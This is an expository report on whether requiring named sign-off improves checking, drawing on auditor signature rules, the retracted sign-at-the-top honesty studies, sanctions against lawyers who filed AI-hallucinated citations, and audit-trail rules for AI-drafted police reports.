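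Accountability is unlikely to improve the work of a reviewer who doesn't have the sources or enough time. Trying harder would not help them find many more errors, so their expectancy, in the terms of the collective effort model, is close to zero. Their best defence is to make the check look thorough. Giving them the sources and enough time would make it fairer to hold them to account and give them a reason to try.

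Someone other than the person doing the checking usually sets those conditions. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that designers of decision aids should consider accountability, as well as the people who use them. Managers make similar choices when they set workloads. A manager who allows ten minutes for checking a long report should have to justify that decision too.

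## Company auditors who must sign by name

Company auditors check accounts prepared by others, and investors and lenders rely on the result. A senior member of the audit firm, called the engagement partner, leads each audit, but in some countries the published report used to carry only the firm's signature. When the law began to require the partner's own name, researchers could compare audits before and after the change. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these comparisons involved professionals doing their ordinary work, with their careers at stake.

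### From the firm's signature to the partner's name

In the United Kingdom, audit firms used to sign audit reports in the firm's name. The official note on *Companies Act 2006, Section 503* (2006) explains that the Act implements a European Union directive by requiring the person in charge of the audit to sign in their own name on the firm's behalf. The rule covers financial years that began on or after 6 April 2008, according to *Audit-related provisions*, a summary by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. The published accounts must also name this person, unless that creates a risk of violence or intimidation.

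The United States took longer to act and adopted a weaker rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, first raised the idea of a partner's signature in July 2009 (PCAOB, *Docket 029*). According to *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019), audit firms objected that partners already had strong reasons to protect their reputations and that signing would expose them to more lawsuits. By 2011 the board had dropped the signature and proposed only that the report include the partner's name. Its final rule, in December 2015, moved the name out of the report as well.

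US partners therefore still sign only the firm's name. The firm names the partner on a separate document, Form AP, which it can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in a company's official filings. Anyone can look up the form on the regulator's website. The PCAOB's *Disclosure of Engagement Partner and Certain Other Participants* requires the form for audit reports issued on or after 31 January 2017.

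### Conflicting results from Britain

Nobody can see directly how careful an audit was. The clearest sign of a bad one is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts that its auditor approved. But in the data Cunningham and colleagues used, companies announced restatements an average of more than two years after the misstated period began.

Most of the studies therefore use indirect signs in the accounts, such as abnormal accruals. Accruals are adjustments to profit that depend partly on estimates, for example of how many customers will never pay, and managers can stretch these estimates to make the profit look better. Researchers predict how large the accruals should be for a company of that kind, and treat a big gap between the predicted and actual figures as a possible sign of manipulation that a careful auditor would have challenged.

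*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) provides the best-known evidence that naming partners works. In the first year of the British signature rule, abnormal accruals fell and companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold. Meeting one can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures. Auditors also issued qualified reports, which state a reservation about the accounts, more often. Comparisons with matched companies in the United States and other European countries generally supported the conclusion that British audits had improved.

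Audit fees rose too. Carcello and Li, quoted in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, suggest that greater accountability may lead partners and their teams to do more work. Higher fees fit that explanation, but firms may also have charged more because their partners were taking a greater personal risk. The increase in qualified reports does not prove that auditors found more problems either, since a nervous partner might add a reservation to be safe.

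The signature requirement was also one of several legal changes that took effect at about the same time. *Companies Act 2006, Section 507* (2006) made it a crime for auditors to knowingly or recklessly include misleading statements in an audit report, and ICAEW notes that the fine was unlimited. Shareholders of listed companies gained the right to raise questions about the audit, and auditors could now limit their liability by contract. A comparison with foreign companies can remove the effects of an international recession but not those of other British laws, so a partner who became more careful in 2009 may have been responding to the threat of a fine rather than to the signature requirement.

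*The facade of accountability* (2025), a more recent study of the same rule, reached the opposite result. It compared UK companies with companies in four European markets that had adopted partner signatures earlier. After the British change, abnormal accruals rose, as did another kind of earnings management, in which managers alter business decisions to improve reported profit. The study interprets the signature as largely ceremonial, especially where lawsuits are unlikely and partners want to keep a client.

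Both studies examine the same rule in the same country, so their disagreement must come from choices such as which companies, years and foreign markets to compare, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, agrees with Carcello and Li. Liu found that analysts had better information about UK companies after the change and attributed part of the improvement to better audits.

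The Netherlands had no tradition of partner signatures and introduced them at a different time from the United Kingdom. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues compared Dutch audits before and after the change. They also compared them with British audits, because the two countries had similar legal and accounting systems. Using several measures of audit quality, they found no substantial change.

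### Newly named and already named partners in the United States

The first American results resembled the favourable British ones. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found better audits, shorter delays and higher fees in the first year of Form AP. But they compared that year with the one before, so other changes between the two years could explain the results.

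Cunningham and colleagues first made a similar comparison, using between 2,203 and 3,226 companies depending on the measure. They then checked whether the same changes had occurred where the rule made little or no difference. Suppose abnormal accruals fall by 5% at companies whose partners' names are newly public and by 4% at companies whose partners' names were always public. Naming can then explain at most about one percentage point of the fall.

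To find audit partners whose names were already public, the researchers searched the websites of 1,500 large and medium-sized companies for records of annual shareholder meetings. For 2016 they found 167 companies whose records named the partner. A second comparison group consisted of companies whose auditors had reported in the seven months before the rule took effect.

| | First year compared with the year before | Compared with companies whose partners were already public | Compared with companies audited just before the rule |
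|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | Fell | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Estimated risk of misstated accounts | Fell | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Probable wrong opinions on internal controls | Rose | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Audit fees | Rose | Rose about 4% more | No clear difference |

Only one of nine measures of audit quality, how quickly companies recognised bad news in their profits, improved significantly more where the rule applied. There was also some evidence that abnormal accruals fell at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits. Signing by name could plausibly matter at such companies, but the researchers tested many subgroups and measures, so a few positive results could easily be due to chance.

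The American study was large enough to make a big effect on accruals unlikely. Carcello and Li estimated a fall of 0.041 in Britain relative to a comparison group. In the comparison with partners whose names were already public, the 95% confidence interval for the American rule ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, so even the largest fall in that range is less than half the British estimate. Chan Li worked on both studies, which makes it less likely that the results differ because the two teams worked differently.

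### Who already knew the partner's name

Audit firms had predicted that the US rule would change little, partly because partners could already be identified and held responsible. That reason seems sound. A firm always knew which partner had led an audit, the regulator could penalise partners personally, and investors could sue them. Cunningham and colleagues quote a retired partner who recalled that shareholders at annual meetings "not only had my name but could see my face".

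Audit firms also acted on what they knew about their partners before US partners' names were public. In *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that when a company restated its accounts during this period, its audit firm often replaced the partner, including on the audits of other clients who may not have known about the restatement. Firms with weak quality control did not replace poor partners, especially those who brought in large fees. When such a firm did appoint someone new, the replacement was no better.

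This suggests that public naming should help most where the employer knows who did poor work and chooses to ignore it. The average effect across all firms could then be close to zero even if the rule improved audits at the worst ones. Firms may also adjust their supervision in response. *Audit partner identification and audit quality* (Lee and Levine, 2020) includes this possibility in a mathematical model of the partner's incentives and the firm's choice of quality control.

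British and Dutch firms knew their partners' names too, so prior knowledge alone cannot explain why the results differ between countries. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the United Kingdom did not allow class-action lawsuits, in which many investors sue together. If British partners had less to fear from the courts, a signature could have made more difference to them. But Blay and colleagues chose Britain as a comparison because its legal environment resembled the Dutch one, and they still found no effect in the Netherlands. Based on these studies, a large, general effect of naming looks unlikely, and some of the British improvement may be due to the other laws of 2008.

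### Signing at the top of the form

British partners sign, unlike American partners, so perhaps the signature itself matters. The PCAOB relied partly on this idea in its original 2009 proposal, saying that "the act of signing itself" could affect people psychologically. The Dutch result counts against it, since partners there also had to sign. But a famous set of experiments once seemed to show that signing at the right moment could change behaviour.

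Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, argued that people usually sign too late. By the time they reach the declaration at the bottom of a tax return, they have already entered any false figures. If they signed at the top, they would have honesty in mind as they filled in the form. Similarly, before opening a document, a reviewer would sign a promise to read it carefully.

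In the first experiment, 101 people had five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles and could claim a dollar for each one they solved. They counted their own correct answers, threw away the worksheet and entered their earnings on a form like a tax return, which they signed at either the top or the bottom. Hidden codes on the worksheets let the researchers see who had lied. Among people who signed at the bottom, 79% claimed too many puzzles, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. A second laboratory experiment with 60 people gave a similar result. In a third study, with 13,488 policies from a car insurer, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which suggested they were more honest.

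Other researchers cited the paper hundreds of times, and governments tried the idea on their own forms. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six new studies with 5,794 people in total, and none found that signing first made people more honest. The team included all five original researchers. One study repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, and the reduction in cheating shrank from about one standard deviation to 0.04 standard deviations.

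Kristal and colleagues also found in the insurance data that, before the experiment began, the cars in one group had travelled about 15,000 miles further on average than those in the other, which should not happen when chance decides who gets which form. They published the data, and in August 2021 Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reported very strong evidence that someone had fabricated them. Just as many cars had supposedly been driven 500 miles as 40,000, and none more than 50,000. Drivers tend to round their mileage when they write it down, but the new readings contained no more round numbers than a random number generator would produce. The bloggers could not tell from the data who was responsible.

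The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where researchers give details of papers they co-wrote. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023) reported that someone had also tampered with the data from the puzzle experiment. Several rows of the spreadsheet were out of order, and hidden information in the file suggested that someone had moved them by hand from one group to another. Those rows showed an especially large effect.

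The replications compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom, so they don't show whether signing is better than not signing. Kristal and colleagues say they have too little evidence to judge. In a small laboratory study, *Collective Honesty?*, 2 of 20 people who signed a statement exaggerated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 9 of 23 who did not sign. The difference was statistically significant (p = .039), but one more exaggeration among the signers would have raised the p-value to about .10.

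Even if signing reliably made people more honest, it might not make them check better. People who inflated their puzzle scores knew they were lying, but an auditor who has overlooked a false invoice can sincerely sign that the accounts are fair.

### What a public name adds

When an employer already knows who did the work, publishing the person's name adds new judges, such as investors, other clients and future employers. In Harkins's experiments, a second outside judge could increase effort, but only because that judge had a way to evaluate the work. A name on Form AP doesn't give investors a way to evaluate the audit when the firm files it. Investors can build one over several years by linking partners to restatements and penalties, but the first-year studies were too early to measure that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which investors were less willing to buy shares in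 a company if its audit partner had worked for another client that restated its accounts. They also cite early market data showing no unusual trading when firms filed the forms.

Named sign-off might have a larger effect on people who review AI-generated work than it had on audit partners if, for example, five employees share one login and their manager cannot currently tell who approved which report. But it might also have a smaller effect, because a reviewer may spend only ten minutes alone with a document, and a missed error may never be discovered. An audit partner leads a team through a long audit overseen by a regulator, and a serious failure may become public.

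The audit studies also measured the accounts, which managers prepare knowing that an auditor will check them. Some of the British improvement could have come from managers who expected a stricter audit and prepared more cautious figures. An AI system drafting a report will not usually write more carefully because a named person will check it, so any improvement would have to come from the reviewer.

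## Lawyers who sign court filings with AI-invented citations

Outsiders can't easily judge an audit, which may be one reason why publishing the partner's name made so little difference. Court filings are a better test of named sign-off because anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether the earlier decisions a lawyer cites exist. If signing can make people check, it should do so here. Yet since 2023, US lawyers have signed hundreds of filings containing decisions or quotations that an AI system invented.

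### What the signature certifies

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every motion or other paper that goes to the court. People without a lawyer must sign their own. Kearney (2026), a federal judge in Pennsylvania, explains in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.com Inc* that lawyers who present a paper certify that they believe, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments and evidence supports its factual claims. They don't guarantee that everything in it is right, but a court can sanction them for negligence, even without bad faith.

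The duty is much older than generative AI. The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that a signer cannot leave this judgement to a trusted subordinate. The Court wanted signers to understand that the filing was theirs alone and not a team effort. This comes close to a legal ban on social loafing, because each signer answers for the whole paper however many others sign it.

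The rule doesn't specify what a reasonable inquiry involves. Kearney quotes an appeals court's view that lawyers must at least read the decisions they rely on, and so confirm that those decisions exist.

### Mata v. Avianca and the AI certificates

The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers did his research with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions, and a colleague signed the brief without checking them. In June 2023 a New York federal judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The software developer Simon Willison guessed at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" other professionals against the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that assumption naive.

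Some judges responded to such cases by requiring a separate certificate for AI-assisted filings. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes one that must name the AI tool, identify the passages it helped to draft and confirm that all AI-generated material is accurate. Will (2025), in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, found several incorrect citations in a motion by a man representing himself, and ordered him to certify his use of AI in future filings. Florida went further and changed its court rules to require that filings include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

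These certificates add little legally to what lawyers already certify by signing. They might still help, because they specify exactly what to check, while Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry. But a specific instruction may not be enough. Students in Skitka's flight simulations made about as many errors with the word "Verify" on the screen as without it. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, predicts that some lawyers will certify that AI tools are unreliable and then file a brief with invented citations anyway.

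Another weakness of a certificate about AI use is that the signer may not know someone else used it. In the *Lifetime Well* case, the lead lawyer said a law clerk had used AI without the firm's knowledge. She could have certified in good faith that the brief was free of AI. Florida's wording avoids this problem because it covers the citations, whatever tool produced them.

To find out whether certificates work, researchers would need to compare similar courts with and without them over the same period. Even that comparison could mislead, because judges may introduce certificates after seeing invented citations, so their courts would start with a worse problem. Those judges may also look harder afterwards, so the number of invented citations they find could rise while the true number falls. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings from both kinds of court would be safer.

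### More than 2,300 cases

The main source of figures is a database that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started in April 2025. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. By 23 November 2026 the database held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

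In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for Maryland's bar association, Langham (2026) used the database to separate US lawyers from people representing themselves.

| US cases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 37 | 524 | 668 |
| Lawyers | – | – | 208 | 256 |
| People representing themselves | – | – | 308 | 405 |

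Lawyers were responsible for a little under 40% of the cases in both years. Judges and expert witnesses account for most of the few cases that involve neither lawyers nor people representing themselves. By late July 2026, cases involving lawyers and cases involving people representing themselves were each arriving at more than twice the previous year's daily rate.

More recent figures for the whole database suggest that the increase has since reversed. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, on pace for about 200 by the end of the year. The drop may shrink as Charlotin finds more of the recent decisions, but the counts have fallen all year.

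Charlotin attributes the fall in invented citations reaching the courts largely to better AI tools that invent fewer of them. If that is right, lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before.

### What the counts leave out

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors, so counts of filings with invented citations can't show how often signers fail to check. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and courts find invented citations in 100 of them. The next year, lawyers file 40,000 and courts find invented citations in 200. The count has doubled even though the error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%.

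AI use has become common. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties. More people are also suing without a lawyer. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, cites a law firm's finding that employment suits filed without a lawyer rose by 49% in a year.

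Detection has probably also improved, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and Charlotin has built an automated citation checker. But detection is far from complete. In *Lifetime Well*, the judge's staff found eight faulty citations in one motion, while the opposing lawyers pointed out only one false quotation. A less attentive court might have missed the other seven, and the database can include only what a court notices and writes about.

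The counts also lack a comparison group, because everyone who files a paper has to sign it. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves doesn't solve this. Lawyers have more to lose, since a court can refer them for professional discipline, and Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state judges have not been imposing big fines on non-lawyers. The similar growth in the two groups' counts doesn't show whether this extra threat works, because AI use may have grown faster in one group, and lawyers might have made many more of these errors without the threat.

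*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 alone were invented. The audit can measure how common the problem is because it started with all the references, not just those somebody had complained about. A similar audit of court filings could give an error rate for lawyers and show whether it fell after a court introduced certificates.

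### Five signatures on one brief

Filings with several signers show more closely what people leave to each other. *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, describes one in unusual detail. Lexos was suing Overstock, an online retailer, over patents on changing the image of a cursor. In July 2025 five lawyers signed two briefs for Lexos, one defending an expert witness whom Overstock wanted to exclude.

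The court listed eleven problems with the citations in that brief. One decision, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist. Its case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that the judge reading the brief had presided over. Most of the other decisions were real, but they either lacked the quotations the brief attributed to them or did not support its argument. Some of the invented quotations also appeared in the second brief.

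The judge ordered all five lawyers to explain themselves in writing. The penalties below come partly from Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026).

| Signer | Part in the two briefs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Wrote most of both, with help from ChatGPT | $5,000 fine, loss of admission to the court, referral for discipline |
| Michael Doell | Drafted early versions of some sections of one | Violation, but no further sanction |
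| Kenneth Kula | Worked on the response to a different motion | $3,000 fine |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer | Never looked at either before filing | $3,000 fine and an order to certify his firm's procedures |
| David Cooper, local counsel | Read both on the day they were due | Sanctioned |

Five people had certified the citations, but the check depended on Seth. Joe said that Seth had the ultimate responsibility for drafting, reviewing and finalising both briefs. Cooper said he relied on Seth and Doell for the accuracy of the citations because he understood them to be the drafters. Seth said he had never intended to file without checking, but his mother and aunt were in hospital at the time and later died. The lawyers did not ask for more time.

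If five signers each had a 30% chance of checking the citations, and decided independently, at least one would check 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. Much of that protection disappears when they all rely on the same person to do it. A single case can't show how often this happens, and this one became known because nobody checked.

Some of what the lawyers did was a sensible division of labour. Kula had another motion to work on, and it would be wasteful for five lawyers to research the same brief. But they seem to have divided up the drafting without assigning anyone but the drafter to check the citations. Cooper's account sounds more like loafing, although he did read both briefs in full and had less than a day to do it. All these accounts come from people who were facing sanctions, and who had reason to say they relied on a colleague rather than admit they hadn't bothered to check.

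Courts rely on local counsel like Cooper as a kind of second check. A lawyer from another state usually needs a member of the court's own bar to vouch for them, and that person often signs the filings too. In *Lifetime Well*, Jeffrey Goldin swore to take responsibility for the filings of Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer, then signed her motion without reading the decisions it cited. Anderson had not checked them either; she had asked her law clerk to "double confirm" the citations and accepted the clerk's assurance.

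Judges disagree about how much to blame the second signer:

- Kearney ordered Anderson to pay $4,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Goldin paid nothing but had to send the ruling and his firm's new AI policy to a local lawyers' group.
- In a Delaware case from November 2026, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway.
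- In a Mississippi case, two local lawyers who had no part in creating the false citations each paid $1,000 for signing them. Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations* adds that the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and cancelled the trial.

The Delaware result is understandable, but if receiving a brief late reduces the penalty for not checking it, other local counsel have less reason to insist on getting it early.

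Kearney also describes a case in which the co-counsel who signed a brief had to pay $10,000 and the lawyer who drafted the faulty section with ChatGPT had to pay $3,000. The co-counsel's firm normally checked other firms' contributions, but skipped the check because it had a long and close relationship with the drafter. Second reviewers in Cymek's experiments also checked less when the first reviewer was nearly always right. A good record from before someone started using AI may be a poor guide to their work with it.

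### What the signers expected anyone to check

The first of the four links between a name and an effort is secure here, because the court knows who signed. The second is strong for invented decisions, which anyone can expose by searching for them. It is weaker when the brief misdescribes a real decision, because somebody has to read the decision to notice. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

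The third link, whether someone will judge the work, is stronger here than in most workplaces because opposing lawyers gain from finding a mistake. Overstock's lawyers, for example, gave the court a table of the false citations. But the opposing lawyers in *Lifetime Well* were much less thorough, so a signer can't be sure that anyone will look up every case.

The fourth link, what signers expect as they read, seems to be the weakest. Cooper read the Lexos briefs and understood their arguments, but didn't check the citations because none "drew [his] attention". Before generative AI, lawyers probably worried that an opponent would attack their reasoning or find a better precedent, and had little reason to suspect that a colleague's cases did not exist. By July 2025, two years after *Mata*, that was a poor excuse, but lawyers may keep their old reading habits even after they learn of the risk.

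A Pennsylvania lawyer's case shows that having to answer for a filing can prompt checks that signing it did not. Bloomberg Law's *Court Cites Lack of Competent Representation in AI Misuse Case* (2026) reports that an appeals court reprimanded him for filing briefs whose authorities he "neither read nor verified". According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, he suspected in early February 2025 that AI had been involved and confirmed it by the middle of the month. Even so, he looked up the authorities only after the court ordered him to respond. Seven of his case summaries were inaccurate, and one authority did not exist.

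Relying on colleagues can't explain all these failures. Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Many solo lawyers have nobody to leave the checking to. They resemble the volunteers in a 1981 study who shouted less loudly alone when they thought nobody could measure them, although a solo lawyer can expect an opponent to read the brief.

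Overwork and ignorance are also plausible explanations. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and too little support, and found that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. Specialist legal products may have added to this misunderstanding. Anderson's clerk had used AI tools from LexisNexis, a major legal publisher, and UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Those tools have probably improved since, but someone who trusts a tool completely has little reason to check its work, even if they have to sign the filing.

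### Sanctions, compensation and discipline

Signing lets courts hold lawyers responsible for a filing, even if it does little to make them check it. Without a signature, five lawyers could each claim that the brief was someone else's work. Under Rule 11, the Kansas court could find all five in violation and adjust each lawyer's penalty to what that lawyer had done.

People harmed by a false citation can also get some of their money back. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a lawyer who had to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000 for the time they spent dealing with invented material. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes another case, in which both the lawyers and their clients had to compensate the other side. Making clients pay is harder to justify, because they usually have no way of checking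 their lawyer's citations.

Professional discipline can protect future clients too. In April 2026, California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* reported that two lawyers faced formal charges and a third had accepted conditions that included a short suspension.

Most cases do not end in such penalties. Langham counts 97 monetary sanctions and 59 disciplinary referrals among the 524 US cases of 2025, or about 19% and 11%. For the first seven months of 2026, the figures were 58 and 21 out of 668, or about 9% and 3%. The share of cases that end in a penalty has fallen, although Langham describes a continuing crackdown. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a decision, and most cases in both years involved people without a lawyer, whom judges tend to treat more leniently.

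Rule 11 sanctions are meant to deter people from doing the same thing again. To reach lawyers who had never appeared in his court, Kearney ordered Goldin and Anderson to send his ruling to professional organisations and ask them to circulate it to their members. He also criticised Anderson for firing the clerk instead of using the mistake to train her.

Goldin's response may be more useful than the ruling. He and Anderson's firm agreed that he would receive every future filing at least 48 hours before the deadline, with copies of all the decisions it cited. He would then review the filing and certify that he had done so. He had already been putting his name on filings, but now he would have the time and the sources to check them.

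## Signatures and audit trails on AI-drafted police reports

A police officer who signs an AI-drafted report is in a better position to check it than Goldin was when he signed Anderson's motion, because the officer was at the scene and a camera recorded what people said there. The stakes can also be higher. *SB 524* (2025), a California Legislature analysis of a bill on these reports, quotes the California Public Defenders Association as saying that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports when they file a case.

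### From body-camera audio to a signed report

The best-known tool for drafting these reports is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells police body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps:

1. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and the software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft.
2. The officer selects the recording, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length of between about 200 and 800 words.
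3. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate them.
4. A language model writes the narrative, with bracketed placeholders where the audio didn't supply something. The officer edits the text and replaces the placeholders.
5. The officer types their name under a statement, then submits the report to a supervisor or copies it into another records system.

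The model works only from spoken words. If a suspect was sweating and kept looking at the door, the draft won't include that unless someone said so aloud or the officer adds it.

In the default statement, officers declare that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits, believe it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy. The promise to testify should make officers take the signature seriously, since a defence lawyer may ask them about every line, but many months can pass before a trial. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast for police and forensic scientists, the former deputy police chief Christian Quinn imagines an officer telling a court, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

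The criminologist Ian Adams, a former police officer, argues in the same podcast that people remember an incident better if they wrote the report themselves. If he is right, the statement about recollection has a weakness, because an officer who has half forgotten a conversation may think a fluent draft sounds right and sincerely sign that it matches their memory.

Officers can check a draft against the recording, which appears beside it on the screen. But when an administrator creates a new type of user account, the default settings block video and audio but allow transcripts, which are enough to produce a draft. Unless someone changes those settings, a person with that type of account could sign a report without being able to check the transcript against the audio.

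Police departments buy AI drafting tools mainly to save time, which gives officers a reason to read quickly. Axon advertised a police department's claim that Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82%, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. Adams tested the tool in a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found no saving, although about half of the officers believed it had saved them time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an earlier analysis of the California bill, suggests that careful review and editing may use up the time the draft saves. If that explains the Manchester result, it is a mildly encouraging sign of how those officers checked their drafts, but a department that insists on the advertised savings may get them only if its officers check less.

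### Squirrels and minimum edits

Axon offers departments two optional settings meant to make officers read drafts before signing them. One inserts obvious errors into the draft, and the officer can't submit or copy the report until the errors are removed. Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a criminal sentenced to walk the plank in a community pool. The errors appear only after the officer has accepted the draft for editing, so the officer can't find them by reading the preview.

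These errors resemble planted test items, but Axon uses them as a barrier and the guide mentions no score. They are also much easier to spot than the mistakes a language model usually makes. The Assembly committee describes a healthcare case in which an AI system recorded a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. A police report with an error like that would still read normally, so an officer could skim for the inserted errors, such as squirrels, delete them and miss the false claim about drug use.

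The squirrels probably do stop officers from signing a draft they haven't looked at, though a name and a log may already do that.

The other setting requires the officer to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. A department can also make this a recommendation, so the software warns officers but lets them submit. Deleting a squirrel doesn't count towards the total, but replacing a placeholder with real information or moving words around does. With a 400-word draft and a 10% threshold, an officer could comply by moving a 40-word paragraph without correcting anything. An officer who has read an accurate draft closely might have to make pointless changes to submit it.

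Even so, requiring a minimum amount of editing may help officers who would otherwise do nothing, because leaving the draft alone would no longer save them as much effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If officers have to edit anyway, fixing a real mistake takes little more effort than rearranging a sentence.

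### "By design"

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One kept no record of which parts of a report the AI had written and which the officer had. The software did not save the first draft or any later version, and the text disappeared from it once an officer pasted it elsewhere and closed the window.

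The logs recorded little more than an officer's request for a draft and signature on the statement. Some departments could not list the reports in which they had used the tool. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to search for those reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for its wording.

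An Axon product manager said the company didn't store drafts "by design", to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon said that Draft One mirrors ordinary police practice, in which departments keep only the final, approved report. It stressed that officers remain fully responsible for the content.

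Axon has a point, since nobody asks officers to keep every version of a report they type themselves. But EFF replied that an officer with a word processor is one author revising their own account, while a Draft One report combines text from two sources. If a report contains a false statement, it matters whether the officer wrote it or overlooked it. The signature makes the officer responsible either way, which is fair. But without the draft, a department can't tell lying from careless checking and has no good way to learn how often its officers correct the AI.

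Axon has since changed the product. Its 2026 guide describes department-wide lists of Draft One use and an option, announced for December 2025, to keep the original draft. The software still doesn't save the edited versions between that draft and the final report. If the software refuses to draft a report because the department has blocked that type of incident, and the officer enters a different type to get around the block, the logs record the switch as well as the signature. Knowing this may well deter officers from cheating, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to read the drafts more closely.

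### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 524 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2025), covers software that drafts police narratives from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. It has four main requirements:

- **Disclosure.** The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it fully or in part.
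- **Signature.** The officer who prepared the report must sign to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts in it are true and correct.
- **First draft.** The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement.
- **Audit trail.** The agency must keep a record that identifies, at a minimum, the person who used AI to create the report and any video and audio footage used.

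The signature requirement is stricter than Axon's default wording, which refers only to what the officer believes and remembers, and stricter than Rule 11, under which lawyers certify a belief formed after reasonable inquiry. An officer who writes that a driver "admitted to two beers" is verifying what the driver said, which the recording can confirm or refute.

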